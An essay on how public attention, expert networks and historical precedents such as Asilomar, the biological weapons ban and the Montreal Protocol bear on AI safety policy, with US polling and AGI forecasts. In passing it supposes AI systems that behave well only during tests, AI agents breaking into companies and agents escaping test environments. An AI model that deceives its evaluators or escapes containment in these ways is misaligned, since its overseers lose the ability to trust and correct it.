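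In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that American public attention to a problem usually rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. **Before the public notices.** Experts or interest groups may already be alarmed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public becomes interested.
2. **Alarmed discovery.** Dramatic events make the public aware of the problem, and people are confident that society can solve it quickly.
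3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually see that a solution would be expensive and would require large groups to give something up.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the problem too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually attracting attention.
5. **After the peak.** Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created during the peak usually survive.

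Downs used smog as one of his examples. Many Americans disliked smog but liked the cars that caused much of it. A driver who learns that cleaner air means driving less may lose interest in smog without changing her mind about how bad it is.

This complicates the case for better epistemics, because people in the third stage lose interest after learning something true. Someone who supports slowing AI down might support it less after learning that a delay could hold back new medicines or reduce the value of his pension, but an honest campaign would still have to tell him.

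Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to harm a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also lack, or have lost, the drama that keeps people watching. AI risk fits the first two conditions fairly well for now, since few people have suffered serious harm from AI and many use it or profit from it. It fits the third less well, because stories about AI agents breaking into a company are dramatic, and more capable systems will probably keep producing such stories.

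### Limited room on the agenda

Agenda-setting theory is the study of how problems come to policymakers' attention. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones point out that presidents and legislatures can deal with only a few problems at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, such as a congressional committee, an agency and the industry it regulates. These specialists often agree, so policy may change little for years.

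When a problem reaches the wider agenda, people with other views get involved and policy can change suddenly. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern "punctuated equilibrium". In the 1950s, for example, one federal agency promoted and regulated American nuclear power, and one friendly congressional committee oversaw the agency. Critics later found allies in other committees, the courts and state governments. The industry was in trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

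If AI policy works this way, it might barely change through years of steady public worry, then change a lot in a few months of intense attention. The direction would depend partly on whether that attention was enthusiastic or critical. Baumgartner and Jones note that waves of enthusiasm tend to create institutions that promote an industry, while waves of criticism tend to break up the arrangements that protect it.

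### Does a new worry push out an old one?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so a new threat makes them less worried about old ones. Earlier research found that concern about climate change fell during the recession of 2008. The Covid pandemic was a good test of the hypothesis because it was sudden, frightening and largely unrelated to the climate.

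Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). On three of four measures, people thought climate change was about as serious as before. On the fourth, which covered their own families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than Covid, and 33% thought the opposite.

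But people talked about the climate much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that people in the United States shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as Covid spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

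In a 2020 conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues reported the same split between attention and worry in six cities. They concluded that people have a finite pool of attention but found no evidence of a finite pool of worry. People whose worry about Covid rose tended to worry more about climate change too.

Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, followed 7,998 Norwegians and found that worry about the climate fell slightly between January 2020 and January 2021. The fall was no larger among people who worried more about catching Covid, so the pandemic may not have caused it. But this is a weak test, because Norway had few Covid deaths and its people were not very worried about infection.

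*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) does support the original hypothesis. In nearly 24 million tweets about climate change, people expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid surged, especially in 2020. But the most anxious people may have tweeted about Covid instead. Surveys that follow the same people over time are better evidence of what they feel, and these mostly suggest that a new crisis draws attention away from an existing concern without making people worry less about it.

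This may be less true of AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry after a decade or more in the news. AI is a much newer concern, so a war or a recession might displace it more easily.

### How worried are people about AI?

Americans' concern about AI has lasted so far. Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In June 2026, 9% were more excited than concerned.

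The June survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, according to Pew Research Center (2026), so the changes since 2023 are too small to mean much. The survey also took place before the July attack on Hugging Face. The question was about daily life, so people who answered "concerned" may have been thinking about their jobs rather than AI takeover.

Other wordings give different impressions. In a November 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, 50% of voters called AI a good thing in their day-to-day life, but 37% called it good for society. A student who likes having an AI tutor may still worry about AI's effect on the country.

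Support for regulation looks very strong when pollsters ask about it directly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But the question paired two attractive benefits with only a vague drawback. If the pollsters had mentioned higher prices or Chinese competition, fewer people might have agreed, which would fit Downs's third stage.

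Far fewer people think the matter is urgent. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, about four in ten registered voters told the pollster AP-NORC that new laws to regulate AI should be a high priority for Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten said so about the cost of living, and seven in ten about ending the war with Iran.

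Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just below gun policy, and the economy ranked first at 84%. The 44% figure overstates how many votes AI could decide, because the average voter called about eight issues very important (the percentages for all 16 add up to 823) and few people can base their vote on that many.

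AI fares worse when pollsters ask voters for their single most important issue. In CNN's exit poll, as reported in Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), the economy, democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime together accounted for 100% of answers. AI was probably not an option, so the poll doesn't measure how many voters would have chosen it, but its apparent omission is some evidence that AI was not a leading issue in national politics.

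Republicans and Democrats report similar levels of worry about AI but give it different priority. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. But in Pew's election survey, 54% of Democratic voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of Republican voters. Democratic voters called more issues very important (about nine of the 16, compared with seven for Republicans), which may explain some of this gap. If party loyalty explains the rest, AI could become the subject of the kind of partisan conflict that Kahan and colleagues studied on climate change.

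Data centres may be the part of AI that most clearly affects votes. In the same Pew survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who support building data centres near them, and only 8% liked such leaders. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that big majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their community. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, making people more anxious about electricity bills and jobs without dominating the campaign.

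A voter whose electricity bill has gone up because of a local data centre pays more every month, so she may stay interested for longer than someone who read an alarming article about AI takeover. Her opposition to the data centre could even slow AI development by making computing power scarcer. But a politician can satisfy her by moving it to another county, which does nothing about misalignment.

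### Does public opinion move policy?

Lasting, widespread concern can coexist with little attention to policy. According to an article in the magazine Resources, by the time nearly all Americans wanted a clean environment, most had turned their attention elsewhere. The article suggests that when people agree on a goal, they tend to leave the means to their representatives. Most Americans wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up but knew little about the bill that would pay for the cleanup. The people who follow such a bill then have more influence over what it contains.

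The best-known evidence that ordinary voters have little influence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 changes to American policy proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the richest tenth, recorded which side the major interest groups took, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

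Gilens and Page found that the opinion of middle-income people, considered alone, predicted policy well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they also accounted for the rich and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, while the coefficient for the rich was 0.76. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time.

Critics point out that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell which group the government is listening to. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model may therefore underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens, and noted that it explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Peter Enns argued the same year that middle-income people often get the policies they want even if politicians are responding to the rich.

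J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed in only 185 cases, about 10% of the total. The rich got their way in 53% of these cases and the middle class in 47%, so the rich had only a slight advantage. However, many of these disagreements were small. In his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens had found that when the two groups differed by more than ten percentage points, policy followed the rich and had almost no connection with what the middle class wanted.

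The critics are probably right that ordinary voters are not powerless, but none of these studies shows that opinion alone is enough to change policy. In a 2003 review of earlier research, the sociologist Paul Burstein concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one when people consider the issue important. If he is right, a politician learns more from the 44% who call AI very important to their vote than from the 80% who want safety rules.

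For AI, the gap between income groups may also be fairly small. In the Fox News poll, voters with household incomes of at least $50,000 were more positive about AI than poorer voters, but the article does not report one group favouring regulation and the other opposing it. Organised interests may matter more. Gilens and Page found that interest groups had a substantial effect on policy, and AI companies can keep lobbying long after most voters have moved on to other issues.

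### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international AI summits show that an agenda can change while public worry stays the same. The first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

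The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, gave much more attention to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. US Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, though one of Britain's objections was that it covered national security too little. In February 2026, India held the AI Impact Summit under the themes of people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

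A loss of public concern is unlikely to explain this shift, at least in the United States, where Pew's surveys found that worry about AI barely changed over those years. The shift does look a little like Downs's cycle, with alarm in 2023 followed by growing interest in what countries would give up by being cautious, but governments had their own reasons for it. France wanted investment in its AI industry, India wanted AI to help its development, and the United States had elected a president who opposed most AI regulation. The summits' names exaggerate the change, since safety remained on the agenda in Delhi.

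The Bletchley summit had lasting results. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and it still tests advanced models, though the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first two full editions appeared shortly before the summits in Paris and Delhi.

### What a brief peak can leave behind

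Downs expected problems to get more attention after going through the cycle than before it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that allowed a comparison of the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

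There are reasons to be cautious about that figure. Their "1970s" lasted until the middle of 1982, while their "1930s" began only in March 1933, so a simple count is biased towards the later period. Education should probably not be among the five, because their own table puts its peak in the 1970s, at the end of the data. Converted to yearly rates, their counts show changes in welfare organisations rising from about one a year before the 1960s peak to two a year after it, but changes in transport falling from about 2.2 to 1.8. The count also includes abolished agencies, which are not lasting achievements.

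Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with Gallup surveys on the country's most important problem. In seven of 12 policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in four more, government activity peaked a decade later. This fits the idea that governments respond to public attention, but where both peaked in the same decade, the data can't show which came first.

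A short peak in public concern can produce lasting laws. Millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. By the end of that year, the United States had a new Clean Air Act and an Environmental Protection Agency, and it still has both.

The speed of such changes depends partly on earlier work. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, but by June 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened his bill. In July, newspapers reported how an American drug inspector had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, off the market. Congress passed a much stronger law by October. If Kefauver had started work only when the story broke, he would probably have needed far more than three months.

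But Congress mostly passed measures that were already prepared, and they did not quite match the scandal. The law's best-known rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. Similarly, after a major AI accident, legislators might adopt whatever proposal is available, even if it addresses a different risk or a company wrote it to serve its own interests. The White House accord came 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but it is voluntary. Anyone who wants a binding law after the next incident would do well to have the text, a sponsor and a plan for staffing the regulator ready beforehand.

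Lasting concern could still help protect a new institution after the peak has passed. In 1972, Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the "War on Poverty", as an agency that had outlived public interest in its work. Congress replaced it within three years and abolished its successor in 1981. But Head Start, a preschool programme the office launched in 1965, had millions of parents who knew what they would lose, and it still exists.

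## Can small informed groups succeed while the public is confused?

A public programme may need loyal supporters to survive, but a few people can start or stop one with almost no public attention. AI development is also controlled by very few people. Trump needed only six executives to sign the White House accord of September 2026. If the heads of the leading companies, their senior researchers and a few dozen officials in Washington and Beijing understood the danger and acted on it, they could slow frontier AI even if most voters had never heard of misalignment. A group that small is also much easier to inform than the general public.

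Having few decision-makers helps only if none of the essential ones refuses. Suppose each developer is 90% likely to accept the case for holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is then 73% with three developers, 53% with six, and 35% with ten.

### Experts and organised interests

Peter Haas (1992) gives the best-known account in political science of how experts influence governments. His *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* describes "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise on a problem and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. For example, doctors in several countries might all believe that dirty water spreads disease, trust the same kinds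 of study and want cities to build sewers.

These networks gain influence when governments face a problem they do not understand. A government that has never heard of the ozone layer cannot tell whether protecting it is in its interest, so it asks specialists, and their explanation affects what it wants. Some specialists then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, where their ideas can outlast the crisis.

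Haas thinks the extent to which states follow experts depends strongly on which states hold power, and he does not claim that experts usually get their way. In the same issue, G. John Ikenberry found that the economists who planned the post-war economy could reach expert agreement only in areas removed from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research looked narrowly at scientists and at single cases. If researchers tend to pick cases in which experts mattered, this literature is weak evidence of how often experts fail.

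Business managers can also win when the public pays little attention. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters care about. Managers largely got the rules they wanted. He attributes this more to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than to campaign donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, explains that managers know much more about these issues than policymakers do, and that reporters also defer to them. The book's main finding, stated in its last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence business has over it.

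Culpepper's finding supports the claim that a small group can succeed without the public, but it also suggests that a quiet debate favours the side with more lobbyists and more technical knowledge. AI companies have more of both than their critics. If the companies want to move fast, people who want stricter rules may therefore need the public to take an interest, whether or not it understands the issue.

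### One biologist and the president

In 1969, the United States had a large biological weapons programme, which the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson wanted to end. He had already encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). He also knew Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become President Nixon's national security adviser. When Nixon asked Kissinger to look into biological weapons, Kissinger and Meselson happened to meet at an airport and discussed them.

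Meselson argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones. He also argued that if the United States showed that biological weapons worked, poorer countries and terrorists could copy a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. The National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary, and Nixon renounced them in November 1969.

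Nixon's announcement left open what would happen to toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes make too. He gave those up a few months later. The introduction to Statecraft's interview with Meselson, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, credits Meselson alone with the toxin decision. That probably gives him too much credit, but he did have unusual access. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* describes his close relationship with Kissinger over decades and lists unpublished papers Meselson wrote for him.

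The public knew little about the secret programme, but by the time Nixon ordered a review in May 1969, chemical and biological weapons were the subject of a major public controversy. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 near an army site that was testing nerve gas, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Much of the anger concerned chemical weapons, so the public somewhat confused them with biological ones, but its anger still gave Nixon a reason to act.

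Nixon also gave up little by renouncing the weapons. His military advisers had not found much use for them, and he kept the tear gas and herbicides. He did not wait for a treaty or for the Soviet Union. His position resembled that of a developer in the worked game with risks of 30% and 60%, where each developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

The United States kept its promise, and Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research. In 1972, countries began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved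 to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

Meselson misjudged the Sverdlovsk deaths for years. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s he found this explanation plausible, while American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a laboratory. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been and showed that they were downwind of the laboratory. He had been right about what the United States should do, but he could not tell from outside what the Soviet Union was doing. If a few well-informed people made an agreement on AI but had no way to check each other's laboratories, they would also struggle to tell whether the others were keeping it.

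### Scientists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species (recombinant DNA). Some of them worried that a bacterium with new genes might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and scientists around the world complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could safely resume.

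Katja Grace's case study of the Asilomar conference describes the group that designed its safety guidelines as mostly scientists. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) includes an account by one of the nonscientists, who says there were only four at the conference. Their task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. The guidelines matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

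The scientists had strong reasons to reach an agreement. It let them return to work and might keep politicians from writing stricter rules. Alex Capron, who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the participants were mostly excited about the research, though the dangers were the reason for the meeting. There was also little money at stake, since Genentech, the first major company to use the new technique, was not founded until 1976.

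The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology research, issued official guidelines in 1976 and could enforce them by withdrawing grants from universities that broke them. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many followed them.

The public became involved soon after the conference. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of the experiments. A panel of residents, most with no training in biology, spent months questioning scientists and then recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards. Congress considered legislation but passed none, and the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than people had feared. The memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, covers the congressional battles of 1977 and 1978 and the "winding down" of the dispute by 1981.

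Asilomar therefore shows that researchers can pause voluntarily, but it is weak evidence that such a pause can prevent a catastrophe. The experiments were probably less dangerous than the scientists had thought, so nobody knows whether the guidelines would have contained a serious danger. The pause also lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments.

### Ozone, spray cans and DuPont

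For decades, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

Haas treats the scientists and officials who worked to protect the ozone layer as an epistemic community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram based on his work, includes Molina, Rowland, researchers at NASA and the British Antarctic Survey, and two State Department officials. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas credits this group with a primary role in collecting information, passing it to governments and manufacturers, and helping them write policy.

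DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first resisted regulation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it joined other companies in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research into the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

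American shoppers acted against CFCs before the federal government did. In 1975, as many of them stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using the chemicals. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. A federal ban on most CFC sprays came into force in 1978. American manufacturers were left with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

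Attention then faded, and the scientific case weakened. In the early 1980s, reports by the National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. In 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Scientists still disagreed about the cause, but newspapers could now describe the loss as a "hole" in the sky.

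DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence in 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer. In September, the company endorsed international limits. By then it also had a commercial reason to want them. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not switch while they could buy the old chemicals. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18 to its cost. Refrigerator makers could afford that once their competitors had to pay the same.

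Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, aiming to halve CFC production by around the end of the century. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that people often cite the protocol as one of the clearest cases of business influence on environmental negotiations. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance behind it "the green and the greedy".

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, thought public opinion was essential for putting pressure on hesitant governments and companies. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, doubts that it mattered so much. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about ozone loss, which ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, behind polluted tap water.

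Both views fit the history if the public had its main effect 12 years earlier. American shoppers who gave up spray cans in 1975 helped make CFCs less profitable, so DuPont had less to lose by 1986. In Europe, where consumers reacted less, manufacturers kept selling CFC sprays and governments were slower to support strict limits. The American shoppers only had to hear that a product might be harmful, recognise it in a shop and buy something else, which they could do without understanding atmospheric chemistry.

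The protocol has lasted. Countries agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and every country has now ratified the treaty, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization's bulletin, WMO (2026), reports that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. At its peak, about 37 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50 million between 1990 and 2010.

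Limits on trade with outsiders gave countries a reason to join, and measurements of the air made it hard to cheat. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. This safeguard against cheating now looks less secure. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

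### What each agreement cost

Experts had real influence in all three cases, but the people they persuaded gave up fairly little.

| Agreement | What the main party gave up | Who enforced it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weapons the US military could do without | Nobody | The United States complied and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Asilomar | A few months of some experiments, then some convenience | The NIH, through its grants | The NIH relaxed the rules |
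| Montreal | A product with low profits | Governments, through trade limits and monitoring | The rules became stricter and every country joined |

Frontier AI is much more valuable than CFCs were to the companies and states that build it. Anthropic's investors expect its models to earn enormous sums, and Trump wants to keep the American lead over China. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, while an AI developer that slows down mostly sells the same kind of product later. A leading AI company might still profit from safety rules that its rivals struggle to meet, and could then support those rules, as DuPont supported limits on CFCs. But these companies and states have more to lose, so an informed group will find them harder to persuade.

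### Routes that need even less understanding

AI could also turn out to be safe even if almost nobody outside engineering understands the risk. The simplest way this could happen is that alignment proves easy, a possibility Karnofsky also considered.

However, nobody can responsibly plan on alignment being easy without checking. A company whose systems are safe and a company whose systems only behave well during tests may both sincerely report success. Engineers would need a way to tell the difference, and their managers would have to listen if the systems turned out to be unsafe. Even if alignment were easy, other dangers would remain, since a perfectly obedient system would still help a user attack a power grid.

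Liability and insurance could make companies careful without persuading them that the danger is real. Many shopkeepers install sprinklers to lower their insurance premiums, and they don't need to know how fires spread. Similarly, an insurer might charge an AI developer more if its agents had access to the open internet. A hospital that bought those agents could insist on seeing the developer's insurance policy without understanding how agents escape a test environment.

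This works best for moderate harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion, or 1% of the expected damage. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there are none for AI takeover. Nuclear power had a similar problem. In 1957, Congress limited what American operators would owe after an accident, partly because private insurers would not cover the full risk.

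Limits on chips would slow even a developer who thinks the danger is nonsense. Suppose a company wants 16 times its current computing power. It will get there in two years if its supply of chips can grow fourfold each year, but in four years if the supply only doubles annually. Such limits can come from shortages of electricity or factories, or from deliberate policy. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, so a few governments could restrict the supply.

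But a chip shortage limits safe and dangerous uses alike, and engineers can partly make up for it by finding methods that need less computing power. The shortage gives people more time, but someone has to know how to use that time. These routes still depend on a few engineers, insurers or officials getting important things right.

### When the small group is the problem

Experts can be badly wrong together. The reports that lowered the estimates of ozone loss appeared only two or three years before scientists announced the ozone hole. Members of an epistemic community share beliefs and standards of evidence, which helps them agree but can also give them the same blind spot. If seven experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. But if they all rely on the same model, and it is right 80% of the time, their unanimous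 verdict is also right only 80% of the time.

A small group is also easier for interested parties to influence. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access. Their advice may be honest, but legislators who defer to it will find it hard to notice when it isn't. The managers Culpepper studied benefited from this kind of deference in quiet politics, and secrecy would make the problem worse.

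Even honest and accurate experts may have no right to decide for everyone. A physicist can estimate how likely an accident is, but her training does not qualify her to decide how much risk older people should bear to make younger people safer, or the reverse. At a reunion held 25 years after Asilomar, according to the participant, the consensus was that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers limited it to safety. They left others to consider larger questions about how people should use genetic engineering. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society criticises later scientists for treating Asilomar as a model of self-government, a practice that may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' authority. An agreement on AI would be harder to confine to technical safety, because the speed of AI development affects jobs, medicine and military power.

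Agreements between a few people can also end when those people leave office. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A later president or chief executive could ignore the voluntary White House accord even more easily.

Some quiet decisions last longer. No later president has restored the biological weapons programme that Nixon ended, and the Montreal Protocol has survived many changes of government. Bartels reports in *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* that Trump, at the request of industry groups, signed legislation that brought the United States into the protocol's latest amendment. Trump distrusted international agreements, but he had little reason to leave one that American companies wanted. Durwood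 Zaelke, an environmental lawyer Bartels interviewed, worries about American support for the protocol but expects the protocol to survive without American leadership.

### The knowledge that can be spared

The three cases suggest that a dangerous technology can be controlled without detailed public understanding. Nixon could end a weapons programme that few voters could have described, and shoppers could damage the market for CFCs without knowing how chlorine destroys ozone. Public attention is harder to do without. In the weapons and ozone cases, decision-makers faced pressure from people who were angry, worried or willing to change what they bought, and the participants at Asilomar faced the prospect of public anger.

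The ozone case needed accurate expert knowledge. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, the world would have replaced a useful chemical for nothing, and if nobody had investigated CFCs, manufacturers would have had little reason to stop making them. The knowledge also had to reach someone with power over the outcome, whether through a friendship, a research grant or a company's own laboratory. Finnveden asks for little more than this, so the cases are stronger evidence against campaigns to teach everyone the details of AI risk than against his view.

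His view also leaves the small group with the harder task of deciding which experts to trust. A minister who hears one expert warn of AI takeover and another call it science fiction cannot settle the matter by deferring to experts. She needs some way to judge between them, such as their record of past predictions or a test that both agreed on beforehand.

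## Which obstacles to AI safety are really gaps in knowledge?

A minister who cannot tell which AI expert to believe has a gap in her knowledge. If she believes the right expert but faces a rival country that she cannot trust, she has a different problem. One way to tell these problems apart is to ask whether the obstacle would remain if every decision-maker had all the available evidence and reasoned well from it.

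Even with better public reasoning, some obstacles to AI safety would remain because nobody has found the answer yet. This scientific ignorance is a gap in knowledge, since a discovery would fill it, but better public reasoning cannot remove it directly, just as clearer thinking by Victorian patients could not have given them penicillin. Other obstacles would remain because people want different things, or because nobody can make them keep a promise.

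| Obstacle | What would be left if everyone used today's evidence well | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about how large and how near the risk is | Questions that today's evidence cannot settle | Mostly knowledge |
| Weak tests for dangerous capabilities and alignment | Most of the problem, because reliable tests do not exist yet | Mostly knowledge |
| Unsolved technical problems | Nearly all of the problem, until researchers solve it | Mostly knowledge |
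| Verification of agreements | Some unproven methods, and states that refuse to let inspectors in | Mixed |
| Commitment between rivals | The temptation to break a promise later | Mostly not |
| Uneven costs and benefits | People who gain from risks that others bear | Mostly not |
| Lack of enforcement power | Rules that nobody can impose | Mostly not |

Better use of existing evidence would not fully remove any of the seven obstacles. Even in the first three, much of the difficulty is ignorance that only research or experience can reduce.

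### How far apart the experts are

AI experts give very different forecasts, which is good evidence that the knowledge gaps are real. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.

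If AGI arrives by then, the median expert puts a 25% chance on it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A minister who took these numbers seriously would have to prepare both for AGI within 13 years and for the possibility that nobody has built it after 39 years.

Experts also disagree about how much AI will change the world. Among those who answered the institute's question on this twice, 53% thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040, and the rest expected it to matter either more or less. They had given the subject some thought. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys. Even if they all adopted the median expert's forecast, they would still be uncertain by decades about when AGI will arrive.

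Some forecasters outside the panel expect much faster progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reports that the project's timelines had shortened slightly by August. The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. In April, the best AI system had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve may still be right about how dangerous it will be.

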